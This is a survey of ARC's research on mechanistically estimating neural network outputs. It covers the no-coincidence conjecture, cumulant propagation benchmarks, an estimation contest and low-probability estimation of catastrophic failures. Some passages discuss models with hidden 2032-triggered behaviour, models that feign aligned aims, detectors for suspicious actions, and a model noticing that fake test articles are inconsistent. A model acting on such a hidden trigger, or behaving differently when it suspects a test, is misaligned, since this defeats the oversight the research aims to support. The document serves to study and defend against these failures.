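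Sophistication separates the two by describing x in two steps. A program specifies a set S that contains x, and a number then picks out x from the members of S, which takes log₂|S| bits. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest program for a set that satisfies

K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c,

where K(S) is the length of that program and c is a small margin. The condition means that the two steps together are about as short as the best description of x, so whatever S leaves open looks random.

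| Object | Set S | Bits left open |
|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Only this string | 0 |
| A million coin flips | All strings of this length | 1,000,000 |
| The ten-bit circuit | All functions of the same ten bits | 1,024 |
| The AND/OR circuit that always outputs TRUE | All circuits of this shape with two mirrored halves | 22 |

The zeros and the coin flips both have very low sophistication, since a short program specifies either set. For the ten-bit circuit, the division is the one ARC wants, because the explanation describes the set and the computing budget deals with the remaining 1,024 bits.

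Under sophistication, selected luck also counts as structure. Only about one in 1.5 million ten-bit functions outputs 1 for at least 590 settings. Restricting S to these functions shortens the description, because it saves about 20 bits and stating the number 590 takes no more than ten. For the original circuit, restricting S to functions that output 1 at most 502 times would save less than two bits, so it isn't worth stating. But sophistication depends only on the finished object, so it would not distinguish a circuit that reached 590 by accident from one that somebody searched for.

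Sophistication can't be computed in general, because that would require considering all programs, no matter how long they run. Ignoring running time also gives strange results for trained networks. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned without any training data, so a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce its weights exactly. Its sophistication is therefore tiny, but an estimator given this program as its explanation would have to repeat the whole training run before it could use it.

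Both measures have versions that count only programs that finish within a time limit. Winer guesses that good advice for AlphaZero might consist of the short program and a series of others, each longer and faster than the one before. What counts as structure would then depend on how much time the estimator has.

The margin c can also allow an explanation to leave out important structure. A margin of a hundred bits, which seems negligible for a network with a trillion parameters, is more than the 69 bits it took to name the coordinated group of 20 units. A rule that changes a model's behaviour once the year is 2032 could be similarly short. If mentioning the rule shortens the description of the network by less than the margin, the definition allows an explanation to leave it out, even if the rule determines what the model does on every input from that year on.

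## Does an adequate explanation always exist, and can it be found?

ARC's plan can fail because a network does something that has no adequate explanation, or because the explanation exists but is too hard to find. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano treats these as separate risks and considers the second much greater.

### The no-coincidence principle

ARC bases its confidence that explanations exist on an observation about mathematics. Fields medalist Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians often feel sure of statements nobody has proved. His answer is the no-coincidence principle, which holds that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason behind it.

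Among the first million digits of π, we expect about 100,000 threes, give or take about 300, and there are 100,229. If 11% of the digits were threes, there would be 10,000 too many, more than thirty times the typical variation. According to the principle, there would be a reason for such a surplus. Mathematicians see no sign of any reason for threes to be more common than other digits.

Some apparent coincidences have an explanation. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Eric Neyman, 2025) mentions a bias in the primes. Every prime above 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and one would expect an even split. But below a million, 39,322 primes leave 3 and 39,175 leave 1. Roughly speaking, the count that splits evenly includes the squares of primes as well as the primes. Those squares always leave 1, so the primes themselves tend to leave 3 more often. Mathematicians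 understand this reason well, although their proof depends on strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

The principle doesn't require a reason for every unlikely fact. Hilton considers possibilities that take ten bits to specify and each have a 1% chance of occurring. There are 1,024 of them, so about ten should occur by chance. Only a much larger number would need an explanation.

A trained network's loss is far lower than a random network's, which is the sort of surprising fact that the principle covers. Neyman found that some researchers share this intuition and others don't. He also found such an informal claim hard to argue about, so he proposed a formal one.

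### Reversible circuits

The formal version concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so the output determines the input. For a reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a verifier V, which takes C and an advice string π and runs in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of the size of what it reads), such that:

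- for every C that has property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept

To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, let n be 20. About a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in 20 zeros. If the circuit shuffles its inputs like a random permutation, each of these has a chance of about one in a million of giving an output that ends in 20 zeros. We therefore expect about a million such outputs, and the chance that there are none is

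(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

or about one in 10^455,000. Neyman suggests making a random circuit from n² layers of n gates, each acting on three bits. For n = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of this kind, so we wouldn't expect even one to have property P by accident.

Yet some circuits do have property P, such as one that flips every bit and so turns n final zeros into n final ones. The conjecture implies that for every circuit with property P, there is a reasonably short string that makes V accept the circuit as plausibly having it. ARC hopes the string would work by describing the circuit's structure, although the conjecture doesn't strictly require this.

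V may accept some circuits that lack property P, so it is not a proof checker. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern. Only 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled bits end in n zeros, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The circuit therefore has P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. The circuits that have P may have no reason for it beyond the unchanged bits. V must then accept them because of those bits, so it will also accept the 63% that lack P. The second condition allows this because circuits with this structure are rare.

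Neyman's first attempt used ordinary circuits with a single output bit, and the coincidence was that the output is always 1. This failed because many natural kinds of random circuit almost always compute a constant, so a constant output isn't surprising. A verifier could also ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few inputs. His second attempt used circuits that map 2n bits to n bits, and the coincidence was that they never output all zeros. A verifier could no longer check this by sampling inputs, but random circuits still didn't behave like random functions. Reversible circuits appear to solve both problems.

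### Could anyone settle the conjecture?

To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every efficient verifier either misses some circuit with property P or accepts more than 1% of random circuits. This would be extremely hard, because the conjecture is a weaker form of a claim in computer science, NP = coNP.

The connection comes from encoding logic puzzles as circuits. For a puzzle with n unknown bits, we can build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. If x solves the puzzle, the circuit leaves its input unchanged, and otherwise it flips every bit of z. An input whose last block is all zeros keeps those zeros exactly when x is a solution. The circuit therefore has property P exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

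A proposed solution to such a puzzle is easy to check. NP = coNP would mean that every puzzle without a solution also has a short, checkable proof that it has none, which most computer scientists doubt. If V had to reject every circuit that lacks property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The 99% requirement is weaker, which makes the conjecture easier to believe.

If NP = coNP were true, V could require a proof, and the conjecture would follow. A refutation would therefore show that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P and NP differ, settling the best-known open problem in the field. ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics either, because it seems impossible to rule out that some huge circuit has property P by luck.

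More realistically, somebody might design a verifier that seems to work, or find circuits that have property P for no reason anyone can state. Neyman writes that if the conjecture is false, and not just badly worded, ARC may lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction. Hilton adds that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if random reversible circuits had property P often enough that it was no longer an outrageous coincidence, but he thinks this is very unlikely.

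A later post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, shows how one might bring the 99% closer to 100% among circuits that lack property P. The idea is to translate each circuit into a second circuit and require V to accept both. If the first circuit has property P, so does the second. If V wrongly accepted the first, the second lacks property P, so V can still reject it. If each round catches half of the remaining mistakes, ten rounds reduce an error rate of 1% to about 0.001%.

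The argument assumes that each translation gives V a real chance of catching its mistakes. The bound on the verifier's running time grows very quickly with the number of rounds, so the argument doesn't establish NP = coNP. The post's author is inclined to think the conjecture is false. ARC researchers replied that the stronger version also seemed plausible to them, and that they saw no particular reason to accept the extra assumption. The *Heuristic explanations* entry in Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, lists a paper by John Dunbar on wide neural networks as a baseline for the conjecture.

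Even if the conjecture is true, it is weaker than what ARC needs. It allows the advice to be as long as any fixed power of the circuit's size. For a network with a trillion parameters, even the square of that number would be far too long. ARC believes the stronger claim that the advice can be almost as short as the description of the circuit. V also only accepts or rejects, while the matching sampling principle requires an accurate number.

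### One estimator for every program

The matching sampling principle (MSP) is the conjecture that suitable advice always lets a mechanistic estimator compete with sampling. As a general case, the Alignment Research Center considers a universal Turing machine U, which treats the parameters θ as the code of a program and runs it on the inputs c and x for at most a million steps. If the MSP holds for U, a single estimator G works for all such programs, given advice no longer than a constant times the program's length.

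This special case would imply the whole principle, because a network's architecture adds only a fixed set of instructions to its parameters θ. An estimator for any architecture can therefore combine those instructions with θ into a program θ′, and pass θ′ to G along with the advice for θ′. The limit of a million steps is arbitrary, but any limit must allow one full run of the network.

The special case is also very ambitious. A few lines of code can test whether a randomly chosen even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that it always is, and nobody has found an exception. If the conjecture is true, G has to return exactly 1 in about the time the program takes to run once. The advice would have to contain a reason for this in a few lines, and G would have to be able to use it. Since programs can test claims from any part of mathematics, G would have to be able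 to use reasons of every kind.

### Is there a language for all reasons?

Matolcsi doubts that anyone can write down reasons in such a general form. Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments, but nobody has made a formal language for them like the one for proofs. He thinks creating one would be a revolutionary achievement and that ARC's attempts have made limited progress.

He also finds the no-coincidence principle itself dubious. While he was at ARC, the researchers looked at many famous theorems and conjectures, and could nearly always find a heuristic argument that seemed about as simple as the statement. They weren't sure about a few results, such as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6. A harder case was the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every n divisible by 4, one can fill an n-by-n table with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half of their places.

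The presumption of independence suggests that large tables like this shouldn't exist. A table with 100 rows has 4,950 pairs of rows, and two random rows agree in exactly half of their places only 8% of the time. If the pairs were independent, the chance that all of them would do so is about 10^−5,400, and there are only about 10^3,000 possible tables. But mathematicians have constructed such tables for this size and many others, and they overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true. ARC found no simple reason why it should hold for every n. Matolcsi thinks ARC is more or less committed to saying that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple explanation.

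An ARC researcher replied to his criticisms that a formal framework that works convincingly on neural networks would also be valuable, even though it is a more limited goal. The MSP fits this goal because each architecture may have its own estimator and form of advice. For a wide network, a list of important cumulants might be enough. This makes a universal language less urgent, but it would become more urgent again for networks that can carry out arbitrary programs.

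A mathematician who spent about three months at ARC had the more basic objection that heuristic arguments mix logic and statistics with no common theory behind them. He withdrew part of this criticism in 2025, after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained the no-coincidence principle to him. A circuit might always output 0 for a logical reason, such as that it tests cases of a true mathematical statement, or almost never output a particular string for a statistical reason, such as that part of it behaves like a random function. A theory of why circuits behave surprisingly would have to include both kinds of reason.

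He still expects sufficiently ambitious versions of the principle to fail. Some true statements have no proof in a given logical system, and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour behind a secret key. The key is mainly an obstacle to finding explanations, though, since the advice string could include it. He recommends that ARC spend less time on universal questions and more on particular systems.

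### Explaining while training

In 2022 ARC gave a reason to hope that finding explanations is feasible. If an explanation takes no more bits to write down than the model, a random search for the explanation takes no longer than a random search for the model. The same might hold for a search that improves the model in small steps. Each small change to the model should require only a small change to the explanation, so a search that starts from a good explanation of the old model should soon find one for the new model.

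ARC knew that its argument was not a proof. A search for explanations also needs an efficient way to score each candidate, which requires a formal definition of a good explanation. Christiano now describes the hope as a hypothesis about scaling. Mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of interesting phenomena by hand, so gradient descent (the usual training method) might likewise be able to explain what it finds.

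The Alignment Research Center states this hope more precisely in its "train and explain" version of the MSP. Let s be the random seed for a training run, which determines the initial weights and the choice of data at each step. A training algorithm T turns s into parameters T(s), and an explaining algorithm turns the same s into advice π(s). The claim is that every architecture has an estimator G such that, for every T, there is an explaining algorithm that takes at most a constant times as long as T and satisfies

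E_{c,s}[ (G(T(s), π(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[ Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)] ]

for every tolerance ε. G must still be mechanistic and take no longer than a constant times 1/ε² runs of the network. The only change to the error limit is that it now averages over training seeds as well as contexts.

Because the explaining algorithm has the same seed as the training algorithm, it can follow the training run step by step and add to the advice whenever training adds structure to the weights. If it takes as long as training does, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. The original principle is the special case where neither algorithm has a time limit, so T can output the worst parameters and the explaining algorithm can output the best advice.

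The claim is only that a suitable explaining algorithm exists for each training algorithm. Somebody would still have to invent one for the methods that AI companies use. Like the average over contexts, the average over seeds allows rare failures. If one training run in a million produced a network with an unusual hidden structure, anyone who deployed that network could get a bad estimate.

ARC has come closest to a real example with its unfinished method for networks with a trained second layer. In November 2025, ARC believed it could learn the advice, which consists of tables of coefficients, in parallel with gradient descent.

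### Why the finished weights may not be enough

In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, Mike Winer wants to watch training rather than wait until it is over and then analyse the weights. Waiting would be more convenient, but in the worst case somebody could have scrambled the network beyond analysis, using a method called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart, so the scrambling hides any difference in how the two programs worked.

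Factoring is a simpler example of how watching training could help. No known method can factor a well-chosen 600-digit product of two primes in a reasonable time, but anyone who saw the multiplication already knows the factors. If a network's behaviour depends on such factors that were introduced during training, an explaining algorithm that watched the training could write them into the advice, while one that sees only the finished network would have to factor the number.

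Ordinary training may not scramble a network in this way. The argument concerns deliberately obfuscated weights, and ARC wants a method that works even on those. If real networks are easier to interpret, explaining them after training might also work, although the explaining algorithm would lose the advantage of starting from a good explanation at each training step.

Watching also creates a practical problem, because companies often continue to train an earlier base model, and Matolcsi points out that an explaining algorithm could not have watched that model's original training. As he understood it, this could make ARC's plan unworkable, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. He also finds it daunting that the explanation has to start when the model is only learning to predict text, yet be general enough to explain whatever the model later learns to do.

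### Why the estimator may trust its advice

The verifier in the no-coincidence conjecture must be robust to false advice, accepting at most 1% of random circuits whatever advice string it is given, whereas the estimator in the MSP may assume its advice is correct. The Alignment Research Center gives two reasons for this difference.

The guarantee of accuracy on average over training runs covers the estimator together with the explaining algorithm that supplies its advice. If that algorithm wrote false claims that led to large errors, the pair wouldn't satisfy the guarantee's inequality.

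The other reason is that some useful advice has no short proof. If the training algorithm searched for unusually lucky parameters, the explaining algorithm can report this, but the estimator would need to repeat much of the search to check the report. ARC argues that if the estimator may accept such a report without checking it, it may also accept a report that an all-knowing adversary picked the worst parameters.

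This makes sense if people designed the explaining algorithm and proved that it works. It is less reassuring if gradient descent finds the advice and nobody has a proof, because developers could then only test the estimates by sampling.

### Compressing the weights

The explaining algorithm needs a format for any structure it writes down. The main candidate from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a compressed description of the weights, which ARC hopes will reduce the worst case to the average case. This description must be a significantly shorter program that can construct the original in time proportional to the original's length. An estimator would then need to work without advice only for programs that can't be compressed this way.

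A counting argument supports the idea that structure allows compression. Suppose an estimator is badly wrong for only one in 2^k possible parameter settings. Any network with one of these settings can be described by its position in a fixed list of them, which takes k fewer bits than writing out its parameters.

But making that list could take longer than the age of the universe. The proposal needs a description that quickly produces the weights, and the counting argument doesn't provide one. ARC relies on a stronger conjecture, that whatever misleads a good estimator also allows fast compression.

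ARC's counterexample, a network that applies a one-way function f to its own weights θ, shows that the proposal can't be right as it stands. Suppose that f(θ) has a mirrored pattern on which the rest of the computation depends. A short description can quickly produce f(θ), but recovering θ from it would require reversing the function. The weights may therefore look random and resist fast compression even though the network's behaviour depends on a simple pattern.

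In this case the advice could describe f(θ) instead, and the estimator could check that description by computing f(θ) from the weights. But in general, this approach requires choosing which intermediate result to compress, and ARC has given no rule for that choice.

It is also unclear whether the explaining algorithm would have time to find the compressed version whenever training has had enough time to create the structure. Neyman writes that he doesn't know, but he thinks the idea is worth exploring. A good place to start would be networks that apply the same random weights at every step, like the recurrent networks in AlgZoo. In principle such networks can carry out any computation, so an estimator for random ones would be major progress towards one that handles every incompressible program.

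ARC still does not fully understand any non-trivial example of structure being turned into advice. Even for its problem about a random point and a random set of planes, ARC did not know in November 2025 whether the estimator would need advice once a training algorithm adjusts the planes to reduce some loss, or what that advice would be.

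## How well do such estimates perform so far?

The estimates perform best on problems that involve no training. The simplest is to estimate how often a random point lies on the correct side of several random planes.

### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

Each of k random directions v₁, …, v_k in n-dimensional space defines a half-space, which consists of the points x for which v·x is at least 0. We want the probability that a random x lies in all k half-spaces. Each contains half of all directions, so the presumption of independence gives 1/2^k. But half-spaces whose directions are close together overlap more than independence implies, and a good estimate has to account for these overlaps.

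The Alignment Research Center handles the half-spaces one at a time. Let h_t(x) be 1 if x lies in half-space t and 0 otherwise. The answer is the average of the product h₁h₂…h_k, which is too complicated to store exactly, so the method replaces it with a polynomial at every step:

1. Start with the constant 1.
2. Multiply the current polynomial by the next h_t, then find the polynomial of degree at most d that is closest to the result in average squared error.
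3. After the last half-space, calculate the average of the final polynomial exactly.

The degree d is the largest whole number for which n^d is at most the sample budget, 1/ε². In 100 dimensions, a budget of 10,000 samples gives d = 2 and a polynomial with 5,151 coefficients.

The case of two half-spaces has an exact answer to compare with. Suppose v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and v₁·v₂ = ρ. The length of x makes no difference, so we can draw x from the standard normal distribution. The best approximation to h₁ of degree 1 is then ½ + 0.399(v₁·x). Multiplying this by h₂ and averaging gives

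1/4 + 0.159ρ,

while the true probability is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π. In 100 dimensions ρ is typically about 0.1. The presumption of independence is then off by 0.016 and the polynomial by only 0.00003. Sampling would need about 275 million draws to be that accurate.

Errors accumulate with more half-spaces, but ARC reports that the method competes with sampling in theory and in practice, on average over random directions. The hard part was making it fast enough, which ARC did by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials instead of ordinary powers.

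The same approach works for other averages of products. A random logical formula can be a list of clauses, such as "x₃ or not x₇ or x₁₂", that must all hold. If each clause counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, the average of their product is the proportion of settings that satisfy the formula. The permanent of a table is also an average of products. Each column gets a random sign, and each row is added up with those signs. The permanent is the average, over all choices of signs, of the product of all the row totals and all the signs. ARC has solved this problem for tables whose entries are 1 or −1 with equal probability.

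ARC describes these methods as relatively general, but they need the random functions to be symmetric in a technical sense. For half-spaces, this means all directions are equally likely. ARC believes it can also handle distributions with one special direction, apart from some details, but as of November 2025 it had no solution for arbitrary normal distributions.

### Wide networks with random weights

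Neural networks are harder because each layer's output becomes the next layer's input. Wu and colleagues studied the multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit feeds into every unit in the next layer. Their networks have n inputs, L hidden layers of n units each, and n outputs. The weights are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The 2 compensates for ReLU, which halves the average square of a value, so signals neither grow nor shrink on average from layer to layer.

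The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and estimates its average outputs over standard normal inputs. Most theoretical work on wide random networks fixes the input and averages over the weights instead. Averaging over the weights would make this problem trivial. The average output would be 0, because each final-layer weight is as likely to be negative as positive.

The main theorem is that cumulant propagation, with its larger tables in factored form, can achieve an average squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², where n is the network's width. Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², because it needs 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. The theorem therefore gives a speedup by a factor of n.

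Tracking cumulants up to order K gives an average squared error of about 1/n^K. Ignoring constants, the costs of reaching that error are:

| Highest order K | Average squared error | Cost of cumulant propagation | Cost of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

The advantage in the last two rows is a factor of n², but the theorem guarantees only a factor of n because the orders are whole numbers. If the required error is slightly below 1/n³, the algorithm has to go up to fourth order, which needs n⁴ computation, while sampling still needs only slightly more than n⁵.

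The guarantee has several conditions. The number of layers must stay fixed as the width n grows, and the required squared error must be no more than about 1/n², which means sampling would need at least about n² runs. The error also can't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n, so the theorem doesn't cover a network of fixed width with an ever larger budget. The proof applies to polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it. The result holds on average over random weights, and its constants are unspecified, so it doesn't establish how wide a network must be before the method beats sampling.

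### Tests at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. They measured the true averages with about 17 billion runs per network and compared methods by the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications.

With four hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth of the FLOPs for the same squared error. The advantage of the factored versions depends strongly on depth:

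| Hidden layers | Compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants |

Wu and colleagues also tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random sampling does. It improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of one to ten, a much smaller gain than the best algorithms achieved on networks with two or four layers.

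For wide networks, the error fell with width as the theory predicts. At third order, increasing the width from 64 to 256 units should reduce the error by a factor of 4³ = 64. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimates worse.

Two details of the algorithm turned out to be essential. It treats repeated units separately, as in a unit's covariance with itself, and when K is odd, it also tracks a single number that summarises the next order. For K = 1, this number is the sum of the units' variances. The average output of a ReLU unit depends on the variance of its input, so an algorithm that tracks only means has to use an assumed value for that variance. When Wu and colleagues removed both details, the error no longer fell with width and the method performed worse than sampling.

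Depth is the main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times

(L/n)^K,

and their measurements roughly agree. Doubling the number of layers therefore multiplies the error by about eight at third order and sixteen at fourth order, unless the width doubles too. The error of sampling doesn't increase with depth at all.

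The method also looks better in FLOP counts than in actual running time, where it is often slower than sampling, except on the networks with two hidden layers. ARC says it made no serious attempt to optimise the code, which spends most of its time on a small share of the operations. The counts also assume that the program calculates each entry of a symmetric table only once. When the basic version multiplies fourth-order cumulants by the weights, the current code performs about six times as many operations as the count includes. Better programming could probably remove much of this gap, but it wouldn't fix the problem with depth.

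### Rare outputs and a training test

To test estimates for rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is greater than 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. For sampling, they used 5,695 runs, which took about as much computation as their third-order algorithm.

At probabilities of about two in a million, a hundredth of 1 in 5,695, the algorithm's relative error was still under 30%. It outperformed every alternative until the probability fell to about two in a hundred million, nearly 10,000 times below 1 in 5,695. Below that, no method was much better than estimating zero.

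One of the alternatives used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the threshold's input, then calculated the fraction of a bell curve with those values that lies above 3. This method did better than answering "zero" but worse than cumulant propagation, mainly because it ignores third-order and higher cumulants. These matter more the further out the threshold is. If a standard bell curve is skewed slightly to the right, with a third-order cumulant of 0.1, the first correction raises its probability of exceeding 3 by about 44%. For a threshold of 5, the same correction roughly triples the probability, and further corrections matter too. A method that stops at third order will therefore fail for rare enough events.

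Another alternative used samples to estimate the third-order cumulants too. It did better than the bell curve but worse than the algorithm that deduced the cumulants from the weights. Since the sampling alternative and the algorithm used the same cumulant method for the final threshold, the comparison suggests that deduction gave more accurate cumulants than sampling for similar computation.

Wu and colleagues also used the estimates for training. A "student" network with 8 units per hidden layer learned to imitate a random "teacher" with 16, and both had four hidden layers. The algorithm treated the pair as one network with a shared input and calculated the expected squared difference between their outputs A and B as

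(E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Training on these estimates and ordinary training both took 256 steps. Ordinary training used 36 random inputs per step, which made the total computation about equal. Training on the estimates worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the estimates have a consistent bias, which can push every step in the same direction, while random sampling errors partly cancel over many steps.

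### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC's contest tests how far others can improve on these results. AIcrowd gives each entry the weights of random ReLU networks and asks for the average value of every unit over standard normal inputs. The ranking depends on the squared error in the last layer, with a bonus for using less computation than allowed. Entrants may run the network on samples, but the organisers expect the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

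Wu and colleagues' conjecture about depth suggests comparing the rounds by the ratio of depth to width:

| Networks | Width | Hidden layers | Depth divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' main test | 256 | 4 | 1/64 |
| Warm-up round | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

In the warm-up round, the best entries appeared to be variants of the third-order method, combined with trained networks that took the cumulant estimates as input. Phase 1 was much harder for such methods because its ratio is eight times that of the main test, which would increase the error of a third-order estimate by a factor of about 8³ = 512.

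According to AIcrowd, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers were still re-evaluating the entries on new networks when they opened Phase 2, so the more detailed figures come from participants. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, jamesrahenry (2026), a security engineer who finished 133rd of 311 entrants, summarised the public write-ups with help from a language model. The census mostly reports the teams' own measurements, and many high-scoring entrants published nothing. The organisers removed two leading scores that no published method could explain.

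The strongest published methods averaged only over input directions, which is enough because lengthening the input to a ReLU network without bias terms only rescales its output. Several teams used a Kerdock design, a set of 66,048 directions spread very evenly over the sphere. In one team's tests, ordinary random inputs gave more than twice the squared error of a Kerdock design. Teams also saved computation by skipping units that were almost never active.

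Team Puffi entered both kinds of method. Its cumulant estimator uses a compressed description of the fourth-order cumulants. The team found that it had 77% less error than the third-order method of Wu and colleagues and 48% less than the fourth-order one, with about half the budget. Its error was still about eight times that of sampling with a Kerdock design on the same networks. The estimator also relied on coefficients the team fitted to 160 other random networks, so it was not purely mechanistic in ARC's sense.

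The team's better entry combined the approaches. It sampled with evenly spread directions, then corrected the sampled averages using cumulants calculated through the first nine layers. This reduced the squared error by about 18% on average, though it helped on only 34 of 50 networks. At this depth, analysing the weights was more useful as an aid to sampling than as a replacement for it.

To test how much a method that tracks only means and covariances could improve, another entrant replaced its estimates with the true values in every layer. The score was only about 40% lower (lower is better) than that of Team Puffi's better entry. No real method would have the true values, so refining such methods further would have gained little in Phase 1.

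AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation. This restores the main test's ratio of width to depth, but based on Wu and colleagues' operation counts, their third-order algorithm would need roughly four times the compute budget. jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running* also compared sampling with analysis at various widths and depths. The two performed almost equally well at Phase 1's dimensions, and at width 1,024 analysis still performed better beyond 48 layers.

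If a mechanistic method wins Phase 2, that will show progress on wide networks but will not change the Phase 1 result. Deep random networks show that the base case of ARC's programme is incomplete, though they are not a counterexample to the matching sampling principle, since a better algorithm may exist.

ARC expected random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because interesting structure is much more likely to arise in them by chance. It listed random transformers as a possible shorter project.

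### Networks with trained weights

All the results so far, including those of the contest, are for random problems or networks with random weights. Only the imitation test involved training, and the estimates had no advantage there. There is much less evidence for trained networks.

Gabriel Wu's estimator for the small transformer that picks the largest number is encouraging, but he designed it by hand for that task. In 2022 work that Wu and colleagues mention, Fischer and colleagues trained small networks on problems such as recognising handwritten digits by calculating how means and covariances pass through the layers. This suggests that tracking low-order cumulants can be enough to train a small network, but the error analysis covered only means and covariances.

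ARC's most general attempt to handle trained weights is an unfinished method for a network with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer of weights. The average of f, the network's output before a final nonlinear step, is easy to compute because it is a weighted sum of the hidden units' averages. But the average after the final step also depends on the rest of f's distribution. For example, f averages 0 both when it is always 0 and when it is equally often 1 and −1, but its average after ReLU is 0 in the first case and ½ in the second.

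The Alignment Research Center gives the estimator, as advice, the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates f. The coefficients fit in the advice as long as the budget, measured in runs of the network, is smaller than the number of hidden units.

If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is also enough time to approximate the cumulants of f by brute force. For less extreme sizes, the method was still incomplete in November 2025, and ARC hadn't yet tested it in practice. Even a complete solution would leave deeper networks and training of the first layer for later work.

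ARC's experiments on trained language models are older and used different methods. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied transformers with one to four layers. They tried to estimate how often a model's top prediction would be a particular rare token (a word or piece of a word) when the input came from a known distribution.

Researchers have compared two ways of estimating how likely a model is to produce a rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the token more likely and draws from those more often. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary samples, fits a probability distribution to its internal values, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the token. Its simplest version fits a bell curve to the difference between the rare token's score and the highest score, much like the bell-curve alternative in the tests on random networks.

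On trained language models, both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling works by finding inputs that produce the behaviour, so it helps little when the search can't find any.

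## Could competitive explanations prevent rare failures?

Most methods for finding rare failures search for an input that causes one. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argued in 2024 that the space of inputs may be too large to search thoroughly, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show that a model is safe. An estimate of the probability of failure, deduced from the model's weights, could reveal a risk even if nobody can find an input that causes the failure. ARC calls the problem of making such estimates low probability estimation. Its *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents this as a possible way to limit worst-case behaviour, including in models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

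Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviours will occur. They add that safety tests focus on finding harmful inputs and neglect the randomness in a model's answers. The same prompt might get a harmless answer a million times and then a harmful one. ARC's methods can allow for this by treating the random numbers that select the answer as part of the input.

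### From a detector to a training signal

The Alignment Research Center proposes a scheme with roughly these steps, where M is the model:

1. Build a catastrophe detector C, which marks each of the model's outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. C could be a group of GPT-5 models that investigate at length whether M is doing anything suspicious.
2. Choose a distribution D over inputs and estimate E[C(M(x))], the probability that the detector fires when x comes from D.
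3. Change D to raise this probability, so that it favours situations in which M is likely to fail.
4. Change M's weights to lower the probability, and repeat from step 2.

This is a form of adversarial training, in which one process looks for a model's failures while another trains the model to avoid them. Usually the first process has to find specific inputs that cause a failure, but here it only has to find a distribution on which the estimator detects that failure is possible.

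Even if the detector works, running it on every output after deployment may be impractical, according to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), because C may take much longer to run than M. If it takes a thousand times as long, checking one output in a thousand doubles the computation needed to run the system, and would miss a single catastrophic action 99.9% of the time. Checking every output also requires a safe way to wait for the result, which may not exist. In ARC's scheme, the extra work comes before deployment. Mike Winer, in ARC's 2026 overview, expects that developers would use the mechanistic estimates to align an ordinary neural network and then deploy that network.

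### Training against an event that nobody has seen

Testers could write fake newspaper articles dated 2032 to provoke the model that behaves well until it believes it is that year, but a clever model may notice that the details don't fit together. Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers can't get right, such as the name of the president. Suppose there are six such details, each drawn at random from a list of 100 options, and only one option on each list would convince the model. Then only one article in 10^12 would be fully convincing, so a million samples would almost certainly contain none.

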